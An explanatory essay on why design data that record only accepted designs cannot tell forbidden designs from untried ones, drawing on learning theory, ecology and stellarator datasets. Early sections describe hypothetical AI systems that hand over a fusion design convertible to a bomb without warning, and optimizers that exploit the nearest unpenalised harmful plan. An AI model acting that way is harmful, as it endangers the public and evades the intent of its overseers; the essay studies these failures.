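# Why positive-only example data cannot separate forbidden designs from unexplored ones

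## What does a collection of existing designs record, and what does it leave out?

Generative design means using a computer program to propose new designs for an object such as a battery, a ship or a processor. Many such programs first fit a statistical model to a collection of earlier designs and then draw new designs from the model. The collection normally consists of things that people built and kept, or that passed checks in simulation. It rarely includes designs that engineers rejected, and it cannot include those that nobody thought of. Researchers call this learning from positive examples, because the program gets examples of acceptable designs but none of unacceptable ones.

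Gaps in a collection of existing designs are hard to interpret. A design may be absent because it is dangerous, or because it has never been tried, even though it would work well.

### Why people turn to existing designs

Someone who asks a machine for a design can rarely write down everything the design must satisfy. De Campos, Drygala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* that designers and customers often apply criteria that nobody has formalised. These people judge a proposal and its simulated behaviour from experience, or even taste.

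*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (John Wentworth, 2020) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a user asks a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The model supplies a design that works as promised, and the user puts the plans online. The user never asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to say so, and nobody can recall the plans once they are public. One commenter objected that this is a story about dangerous technology spreading, not about a machine that fails to do what its user wants. Either way, the user didn't want a generator that could easily become a bomb, and the model was never given that constraint.

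The obvious fix is to write down the missing constraint. Two people tried this at length in an online exchange about a related proposal, which was to specify a fusion plant as something that takes in water and gives out helium and electricity, and to let an AI system search for actions with that result. A critic objected that the system might deliver a battery and a leaking helium balloon, or a real reactor that leaks radiation. Someone who thinks of radiation can add a limit on it, but the critic then listed toxic chemicals, waste heat, and stray fields from the large electromagnets that might disrupt nearby electronics. The defender suggested dividing the job into small subtasks and having people check each one. The critic replied that a robot might move a box across a laboratory by setting off an explosive beside it, and argued that supervising such a machine requires ruling out every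 insane plan, whereas a person doing the job needs only one sane plan.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend), describes the general problem. When designers add a penalty to exclude a bad option, the search is likely to settle on the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. If they forbid a system from using heroin to make people happy, it will probably find another chemical with much the same effect. According to the article, this happens only if the system is searching for whatever scores well on the original criterion, the neighbouring options are too complicated for anyone to describe completely, and the system lacks a full definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses avoids the problem because a person can check all nine squares, but chemistry does not, because the single word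 "nonpoisonous" picks out a region of possible molecules with a very complicated shape.

The article advises keeping AI systems inside categories that people have actively approved, rather than allowing everything not on a list of bans. Existing designs look like a supply of approved cases. The defender in the online exchange reached a similar conclusion, arguing that a robot that has learned from recordings of human workers will not reach for explosives unless the workers did, or unless its later training in simulation rewarded it. Engineers have a similar hope. *ConStellaration* (2025) presents a public dataset from the company Proxima Fusion of plasma shapes for stellarators, fusion devices that hold a hot plasma in place with twisted magnetic fields. It reports that models trained on the data can generate new, feasible shapes without running computationally intensive physics calculations.

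Real designs may contain requirements that nobody wrote down. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* describes two tests on small processor cores. In one, a model received the original core and had to make it faster. In the other, it received written requirements and designed a core from scratch. At a comparable budget, all five models scored higher when they started from the written requirements. This may be partly because the models designing from scratch could drop features of the original cores that the test did not ask for, such as performance counters (circuits that count events inside the processor) and additional instructions. A designer who starts from the existing core inherits the counters even if nobody lists them as a requirement. But the core does not show which features its users need and which are there out of habit.

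### A catalogue of home batteries

In an invented example, a catalogue lists 1,000 home batteries of the kind that stores power from solar panels. Of these, 700 use chemistry A and 300 use chemistry B. None uses chemistry C, which engineers avoided because they knew it catches fire when punctured, or chemistry D, which is safe but which nobody has tried. Someone who has only the catalogue sees no difference between C and D, and more entries of the same kind would not distinguish them without a further assumption.

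The *design space* is the set of all designs that anyone could describe, built or not, so it includes all four chemistries. De Campos and colleagues give the working engineer's definition, in which a design is a list of numbers for geometry, materials and operating conditions, and the design space is the set of allowed lists. The list omits whatever the engineer keeps fixed, so a study that fixes the chemistry at A excludes D from its design space.

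The *permitted set* consists of the designs that satisfy every real constraint, written down or not. For a design x, let a(x) be 1 if x is permitted and 0 if it is not. Then a(C) = 0 and a(D) = 1. A *forbidden design* is any design outside the permitted set, whether or not anyone has noticed, so Wentworth's generator was already forbidden when the model proposed it. An *untried design* is one that nobody has built and recorded, and it may be permitted or forbidden. In the catalogue example, both C and D are untried.

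Engineering papers usually work with something narrower, the feasible set. In *CHORD*, a study of stellarator design, Cadena and Merlo (2026) define it as the designs x for which h(f(x)) ≤ 0 for every constraint function h on a list, where f is a simulator that computes physical properties. In their main experiments, the list has three requirements: a range for how tightly the magnetic field lines wind, a limit on how much the field strength varies, and a condition on plasma stability. They add that these constraints do not fully assess a reactor. A feasible design can therefore still be forbidden if it breaks a constraint missing from the list.

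A *positive example* is a recorded design that people assume is permitted because somebody built it and kept it. A *negative example* is a design recorded as forbidden, such as an entry for C with a note about the fire. An *unlabelled candidate* is a design listed without any record of whether it is permitted. For example, a chemist's list of every compound that could in principle store charge would contain both C and D, with no note on either.

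A *generative model* is a program that fits a probability distribution to examples and draws new cases from it. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, describe the usual aim of training as making the model's distribution q match the distribution p of the positive examples. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the four chemistries is the sum of q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] over A, B, C and D. In the catalogue, p is 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and zero for C and D. A model that offers A and B equally often has a divergence of about 0.09, and one that offers them at 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible. Any model that ever offers C or D has an infinite divergence, whichever of the two it offers. Real training methods minimise approximations to this quantity, but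 they also aim to match the distribution of the examples, and a(x) is not in the formula. Regenwetter and colleagues compare trying to satisfy constraints completely by matching positive examples to learning to sort things into two classes from examples of only one.

The fitted distribution serves as a *data prior* when someone uses it to propose new designs or judge how plausible a design is. How the method then treats C and D has to come from its *inductive bias*, meaning its assumptions about cases its data do not cover. Suppose one method compares batteries by their electrolyte and another by their operating temperature. If C shares an electrolyte with A, and D runs at the same temperature as B, then with the same 1,000 records the first method will tend to favour C and the second will tend to favour D.

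### Why a design may be missing

The catalogue could lack a battery for any of these reasons:

| Why nobody recorded such a battery | Is it permitted? |
|---|---|
| A law or safety standard prohibits it | No |
| It failed in testing | Usually not, though a better prototype might have passed |
| It costs too much to make | Depends on whether the price limit is a real constraint, and prices change |
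| Nobody wanted to buy it | It may well be |
| Nobody thought of it | Could be either |

A design missing from the catalogue has a count of zero, whatever the reason for its absence. The people who compiled the catalogue may also have known more than they passed on. De Campos and colleagues note that most data on mechanical design are private. Design offices store what serves their own purposes. Regenwetter and colleagues mention datasets whose makers searched for valid designs and threw away the invalid ones, losing the negative examples.

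Collections that engineers generate by computer have gaps for more mundane reasons. *GenISys* (2026), a project on designing the systems of a ship together, started from 100,000 random ships. The evaluation ran to the end for 81,675 of them, and none met the constraints; the median ship had 33 violations. Of the remaining 18,325, the evaluation rejected 5,873 as physically infeasible, 2,531 lay outside the range in which its empirical formulas apply, and 9,921 ended in numerical or software failures. About two thirds of these 18,325 ships were therefore never judged feasible or infeasible. The project then repaired a selection of the less bad designs and obtained 16,247 feasible ones from 117,999 attempts. Someone who received only those 16,247 could not tell which of these reasons explained why any other ship was missing. Even the project's own record is incomplete, since one design that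 met the numerical rule for repair is absent from the saved selection without explanation.

Cadena and Merlo evaluated 5.09 million plasma shapes in 204 optimisation runs. Of these, 1.01 million satisfied the constraints, and 100,000 of those were released. They concentrated the data on two families, one in which the central magnetic field line is nearly flat and one in which it twists strongly out of the plane, and deliberately left the range between them thinly covered. They warn that the collection is not a uniform survey of feasible stellarators, and that a gap in the data does not prove a gap in the full feasible set.

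They also blended the numbers describing a shape from one family with those of a shape from the other. Of the designs sampled from the middle of the path, 28% met the constraints in the simulator, and the figure reached 81% with the best version of their learned model. The region between the families therefore contains both feasible and infeasible shapes, which a person could not have known from the 100,000 feasible examples alone. Their model used more than those examples, because it included information from a fast predictor of the physics that they had trained on the failed shapes as well.

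Other researchers see a gap mainly as an opportunity. In *Diffusion for Fusion*, Padidar, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model on QUASR, a repository of more than 300,000 stellarators, and remark that its sparse coverage of the possible target properties leaves plenty of opportunity for novel designs. They may be right about many of the empty regions, but the emptiness itself is not evidence of this, because the repository's makers had searched only for devices with a particular magnetic symmetry and no electric current in the plasma.

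### Built does not mean safe

The entries that a collection does contain also need caution. Padidar and colleagues evaluated stellarators with VMEC, a standard code for computing the magnetic equilibrium. VMEC returned no solution for about 41% of the designs in the training data, and they left such cases out of their reported results. Many of those designs may be good, since VMEC has trouble with strongly shaped plasmas, but a design's inclusion in the dataset does not mean that VMEC solved it. The researchers later found that roughly 8% of the data appeared twice. Retraining on a corrected set left their main results unchanged, but duplicates on that scale would matter to anyone who treats a count like 700 to 300 as a measure of what works.

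Whether a design passes also depends on how much constraint violation the checker tolerates. Cadena and Merlo tested 1,200 generated designs with a more accurate simulation for a public benchmark that tolerates a 1% violation of its constraints. With this tolerance 93% of the designs passed, and without it 81.4% did.

A collection of existing designs also leaves out constraints that nobody checked. A catalogue of power sources would include Wentworth's generator as a positive example because people built it, it worked as planned, and they kept it. The same could happen with the batteries. If cells of chemistry A begin to give off a toxic gas after fifteen years, and the oldest unit in the catalogue is ten years old, then all 700 entries are forbidden designs recorded as good ones.

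A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* described how the record could be skewed as well as incomplete. Suppose every easy fusion design can become a bomb, and 99% of the people who invent one realise this and stay quiet, while the other 1% publish. A model trained on what people have written would then learn about fusion generators only from inventors who missed the danger.

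## Why do forbidden and untried designs look the same in the data?

A battery enters the catalogue if it is permitted and somebody builds and records it. Each count therefore depends on the product of two unknown quantities, so it is zero both for C, the chemistry that catches fire, and for D, the safe one that nobody has tried.

### Exploration times permission

The *exploration rate* e(x) is the rate at which people build and record designs of kind x if those designs are permitted. For a forbidden design, it describes what people would have done had the design been permitted. New entries of kind x reach the catalogue at the rate e(x)a(x), so their share of all entries is

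p(x) = e(x)a(x) / Σ e(y)a(y),

where the sum runs over the whole design space. The denominator only makes the shares add up to 1, so p(x) is proportional to e(x)a(x). With enough entries, anyone can estimate the product precisely. If the product is zero, then e(x) is zero, or a(x) is zero, or both are. The formula is generous to the data, since it assumes that no forbidden design, such as a battery that turns toxic after fifteen years, ever enters the catalogue.

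Ecologists face the same problem when they map species from reported sightings. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, studied records of 36 eucalypt species in southeastern Australia. The records list places where somebody noticed a tree, but not places where somebody looked and found none. In their model, the density of records at a place is the density of trees multiplied by the fraction of trees that people record. They estimate that fraction at about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney and 3 in 10 million in the rugged inland, so an inland area with no records may still have many trees. If trees were twice as common everywhere and people recorded each one half as often, the records would follow the same probability distribution, so no number of sightings could distinguish the two cases.

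Medical records have similar gaps. A patient with no recorded diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or untested. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) define e(x) as the probability that a positive case with attributes x is recorded. They call the problem "ill-defined" when e(x) is unknown, because a rare disease and rare testing explain a missing diagnosis equally well.

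### Two worlds with the same catalogue

In one possible world, the *fire world*, C is forbidden, and engineers would add two C batteries a month if it were safe. In another, the *neglect world*, C is permitted but nobody ever tries it. The other three chemistries are the same in both worlds.

| New entries per month, e × a | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire world | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
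| Neglect world | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

In both worlds the catalogue grows by about ten batteries a month, and each new entry is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. A particular sequence of 700 A's and 300 B's therefore has the same probability in the fire world as in the neglect world, 0.7⁷⁰⁰ × 0.3³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. Every other sequence of A's and B's is also equally probable in the two worlds, and any sequence that includes a C has probability zero in both.

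The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data in one world divided by their probability in the other. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) calls this ratio the Bayes factor and explains that the odds after seeing data equal the odds before multiplied by it. Here the ratio is 1 for every catalogue that could occur, so an engineer who gave odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the fire world before opening the catalogue should still give 4 to 1 after reading all 1,000 entries.

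Adding a million more batteries would leave the odds at 4 to 1. Each additional A multiplies both probabilities by 0.7, and each additional B multiplies both by 0.3, so their ratio stays at 1.

The same argument works for any number of chemistries. Any set of designs that contains the whole catalogue could be the exact set of permitted designs. If people explore each design in the set at a rate proportional to its share of the catalogue, which is zero for missing designs, the product e(x)a(x) matches the catalogue everywhere. All such sets therefore fit the data equally well. If a chemist can name 20 chemistries that the catalogue lacks, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible permitted sets, ranging from only the recorded chemistries to the recorded ones plus all 20 others.

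The ratio is exactly 1 because e(C) is exactly zero in the neglect world. If e(C) were small but positive, a long catalogue without C would be some evidence that C is forbidden. But without a known lower bound on e(C), for a catalogue of any given length, e(C) could be low enough to keep the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

### Why more data and larger models do not help

A quantity is *non-identifiable* when different values of it give the observations exactly the same probabilities. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification", divided inference into two steps in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). The first is to infer the probability distribution that produced the observations, and the second is to infer the process behind that distribution. In the battery example, the first step is to estimate p from the 1,000 entries, and the second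 is to infer e and a from p. A larger catalogue helps only with the first step.

Koopmans isolated the remaining difficulty by imagining that someone already knows the whole distribution, which no finite number of observations could supply. Manski (2024) concludes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. Solving one requires either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

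More data can fix an ordinary shortage, and checking the records can usually fix noise, but neither changes the odds that C is forbidden rather than untried. With 1,000 batteries, an estimate of A's share has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points if the entries are independent, and a million more batteries reduce this to about 0.05 points. A clerk who has typed some A's as B's can go back and check them.

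Some facts about e and a can still be identified from the data. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that gives the data the same distribution, a criterion that *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) applies to one quantity at a time. If the entries are trustworthy, a(A) is 1 in every such model, and people explore A and B in the ratio 7 to 3. But a(C) and a(D) are each 0 in some of these models and 1 in others, so neither is identifiable. The number of permitted chemistries is not identifiable for the same reason.

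A larger model with better training can come closer to p. Regenwetter and colleagues found that a generative model trained on 30,000 valid ship hulls produced valid hulls only 6% of the time. They attribute such errors to the mismatch between the model's distribution and the real one when data are limited. In theory, this mismatch shrinks as data accumulate. But even someone with a battery model that matched p exactly could not tell from it which of the two missing chemistries catches fire.

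A preference for simple explanations may not break the tie. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues this for a similar problem, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who takes the long way home may enjoy walking, or may not know the short way. Behaviour depends on both a person's goals and their method of choosing actions, and for any goals there is some method that would produce the observed behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour does not determine the goals.

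Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to infer their goals. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits, and an explanation that reverses all of the person's goals is about as simple as the sensible one. The catalogue also has extreme explanations that are about equally short, such as "everything is permitted, and habit explains the gaps" and "only what people have built is permitted". Someone may have good reasons to prefer one of them, but those reasons do not come from the entries.

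Bayesian statistics always gives some answer because it starts from beliefs held before seeing the data. Beliefs about a non-identifiable quantity can even change, if a person links it to something the data do show. Suppose an engineer is sure that nobody has tried C. She gives B a 50% chance of being permitted, and she gives C an 80% chance if B is permitted and a 20% chance if it is not. Her overall probability that C is permitted is 50%. The first B in the catalogue raises it to 80%, and the other 299 do not change it. The rise came from her belief that B and C go together, which she could not check against the catalogue. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) calls the general point "no Bayesian free lunch": a non-identified model always has some quantities about which the data provide no information. If the engineer had not linked C to B, a(C) would have been one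 of them.

### When the argument stops working

The two-world argument relies on being free to choose e(C). Suppose a laboratory builds a prototype of every chemistry on a published list, tests it properly, and adds each one that passes to the catalogue. If C is on the list but missing from the catalogue, the neglect world is impossible because C must have been tested and failed.

Partial knowledge of e also helps. Bekker and Davis give the example of a hospital with a fixed testing protocol. If the protocol tests one in four patients of a certain kind, and 10% of all such patients have a recorded diagnosis, then about 40% have the disease, assuming the test misses nobody. The calculation divides the recorded rate by e(x), so it can't be done where e(x) is zero. If we learn that nobody has ever tried D, we can explain why D is missing, but we still don't know whether it is safe.

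Fithian and colleagues considered several ways to separate where eucalypts grow from where people look for them. One is to model how often people visit a place using factors such as its distance from roads and cities. This works poorly if the same factors also affect where the trees grow. In their region, the daily temperature range changes with distance from the coast, and most people live near the coast, so a scarcity of records inland could reflect either the climate or the lack of visitors. This problem is likely to be acute for designs. Engineers avoid chemistries that look dangerous, so a property such as a flammable electrolyte may lower both e and a.

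Their preferred method adds survey data from more than 32,000 sites where ecologists recorded absences as well as presences. It also assumes that observers under-record a given place by the same factor for every species, so it can use records of common species to identify where people rarely look. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if, for example, most people who record one species live in Sydney and most who record another live in Newcastle.

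Ecologists have disputed how much they can learn from sightings without such help. Hastie and Fithian (2013), in *Inference from presence-only data; the ongoing controversy*, challenged a method that claimed to estimate the overall probability of finding a species from sightings and a background sample of locations. They argued that such an estimate requires "unjustified simplifying assumptions". Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, found that one established method often gave unreliable estimates even when its stated conditions held. They propose a condition less demanding than knowing in advance how common the species is, but they agree that some additional assumption is necessary, so the remaining disagreement is over which assumptions are reasonable.

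Estimating the size of a hidden population from several incomplete lists requires the same sort of assumption, in this case about the people who appear on none of the lists. According to *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), a usable model must include a rule that derives the chance of being missed by every list from how the lists overlap. Researchers cannot confirm this rule from the lists because they have no data on the people missing from all of them.

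An assumption about the permitted set can also help. If safe operating temperatures form a single unbroken range, then safe batteries at 10°C and 40°C show that 25°C is safe too. Without such an assumption, the examples show only that 10°C and 40°C are safe. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that positive samples "give no information about the negative region".

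The argument is also limited to the catalogue. Suppose a fire brigade reports that a punctured C battery burst into flames, and that such a report is 50 times as likely in the fire world as in the neglect world. That single report moves the engineer's odds from 4:1 to 200:1, although a million catalogue entries had left them unchanged. A language model that has read such reports, or has learned chemistry and safety standards from its training text, may correctly identify C as dangerous. A program with an accurate simulator of punctured cells may do so too.

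### The objection from similarity

Engineers know what a battery contains and how it works, not just the letter that labels its chemistry, so they expect a battery that closely resembles a safe one to be safe. This is often sensible, and a model that judges missing designs by their resemblance to recorded ones may do well in practice. However, the expectation is an assumption about a(x), and somebody has to decide what counts as resemblance.

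In the earlier case, C shares A's electrolyte and D shares B's operating temperature. If C runs 200°C hotter than either recorded chemistry and D's electrolyte is new, a person must decide how many degrees a change of electrolyte is worth before saying which design is closer to the known batteries. C is closer if the answer is 300, and D is closer if it is 100. Both answers are compatible with every entry in the catalogue.

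One could let a model learn its own measure of similarity and test it on entries held back from training. This would identify the measure that best predicts what people build and record, which is again the product of e and a. For example, engineers might stick to familiar electrolytes because their suppliers stock them. A measure that weighted the electrolyte heavily would then predict new entries very well, and it would favour C.

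Another popular measure is density, which treats a design as normal if many recorded designs lie near it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the result can depend on the scale used to describe the design, even if we know the true distribution exactly. Suppose the density of batteries is 0.4 per millimetre at a casing thickness of 1 mm and 0.2 per millimetre at 4 mm. The thinner casing then looks more normal. If an engineer records the natural logarithm of the thickness instead, each density is multiplied by the thickness in millimetres, which gives 0.4 for the thin casing and 0.8 for the thick one. The thicker casing now looks more normal, even though the batteries are the same.

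Le Lan and Dinh contrast this with ordinary classification, which uses labelled examples of both classes. With enough data, the choice of description should stop mattering in that setting, because each example keeps its label under any description. The battery catalogue has no examples labelled as forbidden.

Counting every possible property equally doesn't help either. There are 16 ways to pick a group from the four chemistries, including the empty group and the group of all four. If belonging to a group counts as a property, then A shares exactly four properties with C and four with D, and every other pair also shares four. One chemistry can be more similar to A than another only if some properties count for more than others.

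An engineer can have good reasons to weight these differences unequally. If she knows that this type of electrolyte becomes unstable at high temperatures, she can reasonably treat the extra 200°C as more important than an unfamiliar ingredient, and so distrust C. She would have learned that from laboratory tests or fires, because every battery in the catalogue runs at a temperature where the electrolyte is stable.

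## Which sets can be learned from positive examples alone?

Learning theorists represent an assumption such as "safe temperatures form a single unbroken range" as a collection of candidate sets, one of which is the true permitted set. In this example, the candidates are all possible temperature ranges. They ask whether any method could find the true set, or something close to it, from positive examples alone. The answer depends on the collection, and for some very simple collections no method works.

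### Learning as a guessing game

E. Mark Gold introduced the first formal version of this question in 1964. He was thinking of how children learn to speak. They hear many correct sentences, but adults rarely point out incorrect ones. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) describes Gold's model as a game. A teacher thinks of a set of whole numbers and reveals its members one at a time. The learner guesses the set after each number, but the teacher never confirms a guess. After seeing 6 and 18, the learner might guess the multiples of 6. If the teacher later reveals 14, that guess is wrong, and the learner might switch to the even numbers.

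The teacher must reveal only members of the set and must eventually reveal every one, in any order and with any number of repeats. The learner *identifies the set in the limit* if, for every such sequence, its guesses eventually stop changing and the last one is right. A collection of sets is identifiable in the limit if a single learner can do this for all of them. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) explains that the definition needs a whole collection because a learner that always gives the same answer identifies one set without learning anything.

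This standard is lenient because the learner may make any finite number of mistakes, may use any number of examples, and need not know when it has finished. The collection of all finite sets meets the standard because the learner can always guess the set of numbers it has seen so far. Once every member of the set has appeared, the guess is right and stays right.

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a collection from positive examples alone if it contains every finite set and even one infinite set.

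Suppose the designs are battery packs with 1, 2, 3 or any larger number of cells. The candidates for the permitted set are every finite set of pack sizes, plus the set of all sizes. An adversary takes the teacher's place and repeatedly shows the one-cell pack until the learner guesses that only one-cell packs are permitted. The learner must eventually make this guess, because otherwise the adversary could show one-cell packs forever and the learner would fail to learn the set that contains only that size.

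The adversary then shows the two-cell pack until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then the three-cell pack until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. If the learner never guesses the set for some stage, the adversary repeats that stage's pack forever, and the learner fails on a finite set. If the learner completes every stage, every pack size eventually appears, so the examples are a fair presentation of the set of all sizes. But the learner returns to a finite guess at every stage, so it never settles on the right answer.

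Shafer's proof is slightly different. Any learner that can identify the infinite set must have a *locking sequence*, a finite run of examples after which no further member of the set changes the learner's guess. The adversary presents this run and then repeats its first item forever. The learner keeps guessing the infinite set, although the true set may contain only the items in the run.

Both proofs rely on the fact that a positive example can show that a guess is too small but never that it is too large. For example, a four-cell pack will correct a learner that wrongly rejects such packs when one appears, but no list of permitted packs can correct a learner that wrongly accepts them.

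### When a learner can avoid guessing too much

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections avoid this problem. A *tell-tale* for a candidate set L is a finite subset T of L such that no other candidate both contains T and lies entirely inside L. Once every item in T has appeared, the learner can guess L without risk that the true set is a smaller one inside it. Angluin's theorem covers numbered collections in which a computer can check whether any given item belongs to any given set. Such a collection is identifiable in the limit if and only if every set in it has a tell-tale and a program can list the tell-tales.

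The learner used to prove the theorem goes through the numbered candidates and guesses the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared. Suppose a wrong candidate comes early in the list and passes this test. Since its tell-tale has appeared, the true set cannot be a strict subset of it and must have some member that the candidate lacks. That member will eventually appear, and the learner will then drop the candidate for good.

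If exactly one design in an infinite numbered list is forbidden, the candidate sets are "everything except design 1", "everything except design 2" and so on. None of these sets contains another, so the empty set is a tell-tale for each. The learner guesses that the forbidden design is the lowest-numbered one it has not seen. If design 4 is forbidden, the learner settles on it once it has seen designs 1, 2 and 3.

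If we add the candidate "everything", meaning that nothing is forbidden, it has no tell-tale, because any finite group of designs leaves out some design k, and "everything except k" contains the group while being strictly smaller than "everything". So someone can identify the forbidden design in the limit if they know that exactly one is forbidden, but not if they know only that at most one is.

Angluin also showed that a simpler condition is enough to make a collection identifiable, namely that each item belongs to only finitely many of the candidates. The sets of multiples meet this condition. For example, 12 is a multiple of only 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Lange and colleagues describe one method for such collections, which is to guess the set of items common to all the candidates that contain every example so far. After 12 and 18, those candidates are the sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6,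 so the guess is the multiples of 6.

Gold's model puts no limit on how long the learner takes, and it doesn't account for how often each example occurs. Shafer gives the example of Bob, who eats at a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad, and who never orders the salad. In Gold's model, it makes no difference whether Bob has ordered pasta and soup once each or a million times each. A probabilistic model can better account for both learning time and frequency.

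### Learning a set approximately

Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable" is the usual starting point for *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which a learner must be nearly right with high probability after a fixed number of examples. In the standard version, the learner gets both positive and negative examples. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in "What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?", note that Valiant's own model instead supplied only positive examples, let the learner ask whether particular items belonged to the set, and ruled out false positives. Valiant defended the focus on positive examples by saying that, in describing elephants, "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants."

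*Positive-only PAC learning* assumes a probability distribution over the whole design space, including the forbidden part. The learner receives n independent draws from the permitted part and outputs a set. The set's error is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh draw from the whole distribution. A collection of candidate sets is learnable if, for any error ε and failure probability δ above zero, some number of examples keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every distribution and every true set in the collection.

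Because the error is measured over all designs, including forbidden ones, the learner can't just accept every design. A learner that did so would agree with every possible positive example, but its error would be 50% if half of the distribution lay on forbidden designs.

The opposite strategy, the *closure rule*, is more useful. It accepts only the designs that belong to every candidate set containing all the examples seen so far. These designs form the *closure* of the examples. Since the true set is one of those candidates, it contains the closure, so the rule never accepts a forbidden design. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a learner that cannot ask questions must stay within the closure to avoid all false positives.

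For temperature ranges, the closure runs from the coldest recorded battery to the hottest. The rule can err only by excluding safe temperatures beyond those two ends. A new safe battery, drawn after the first n, falls outside the closure only if it is the coldest or the hottest of all n + 1. Each battery is equally likely to be the coldest, so the new one is the coldest with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and the same goes for the hottest. The expected share of safe batteries that the rule misses is therefore at most 2/(n + 1). This bound is 20% after 9 examples and 1% after 199, whatever the distribution of temperatures.

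The argument extends to several properties if each has its own safe range. With ten such properties, a new safe battery falls outside the closure only if at least one property is higher or lower than in every example. That can happen in 20 ways, so the expected share of safe batteries missed after n examples is at most 20/(n + 1). Bringing this bound down to 1% takes 1,999 examples.

### Why an unknown trade-off defeats the learner

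Suppose instead that a battery is safe if some weighted sum of its temperature and voltage stays below a limit, but nobody knows the weights or the limit. On a chart of temperature against voltage, a straight line separates the safe batteries from the unsafe ones, so the candidates are all the *half-planes*, the regions on one side of a straight line. The closure of a group of points is now the smallest convex polygon that contains them, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

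In a hypothetical case, 10,000 possible batteries are spaced evenly around a circle on this chart, all safe and equally common. The learner receives 100 examples. The polygon with corners at those examples contains none of the other batteries on the circle, so the closure rule rejects at least 99% of the safe batteries.

A less cautious rule also fails. To keep its error to 1% when all 10,000 batteries are safe, a learner has to accept at least 9,900 of them, including about 99% of those it has not seen. But a straight line can separate any single battery from the rest of the circle, so the candidates also include half-planes that contain all the batteries except one. An adversary can pick this one forbidden battery at random and put half of the distribution on it. The learner never sees it, but a sample of 100 would probably have missed it even if it were safe, so the learner still accepts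 it about 99% of the time. When it does, its error is at least 50%. A sample of 10,000 doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary can use a circle of a million points.

B. K. Natarajan showed in 1987 that half-planes are not learnable from positive examples, a result that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites. Half-planes are learnable from positive and negative examples together, because a collection is learnable from both kinds exactly when its *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points from which the candidate sets can pick out every possible subset. Temperature ranges have a VC dimension of 2, because they can pick out any subset of two points, but no single range can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3.

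Learning from positive examples alone requires a stricter condition. Mihaly Gereb-Graus established in 1989 that a collection of candidate sets can be learned this way if and only if the enlarged collection, containing every overlap of finitely many candidates, has a finite VC dimension. This result assumes that the learner may answer with any set. Temperature ranges meet the condition because two ranges overlap in another range or not at all, so the VC dimension stays at 2. Half-planes fail it because their overlaps include polygons with any number of sides. Given any number of points on a circle, a single line can cut off each unwanted point, so polygons can pick out every subset and their VC dimension is infinite.

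So positive examples can reveal separate limits on temperature and voltage, but not an unknown trade-off between them.

The collection in which exactly one design on an infinite list is forbidden also fails this test, although its members are identifiable in the limit. Overlaps of its candidates can exclude any finite group of designs, so the collection of overlaps has infinite VC dimension. Gold's learner succeeds once every design numbered lower than the forbidden one has appeared, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that. Hanneke and colleagues show that if "nothing is forbidden" is also a candidate, the collection remains unlearnable in Valiant's model even when the learner may ask about designs of its own choosing, although the collection itself has a VC dimension of only 1.

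*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) concludes that almost no interesting collections are learnable in this worst-case sense. The paper gets much better results by limiting how unusual the distribution can be and giving the learner a second, unlabelled sample.

Positive examples work well when a collection contains the overlaps of its own members. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives the example of boxes with a separate range for each property. For such collections with VC dimension d, the closure rule needs a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that this matches, up to a constant factor, the best possible rate for learners that also receive negative examples. In the worst case, negative examples can therefore reduce the number of examples needed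 by only a constant factor, provided the set being learned belongs to the collection.

### What changes if the answer must be one of the candidates

For half-planes, the closure rule gives a polygon, which is not a half-plane. A *proper* learner must answer with one of the candidates, so that its answer has the structure people assume the true set has. This requirement changes which collections are learnable from positive examples alone, though not which are learnable in ordinary PAC learning.

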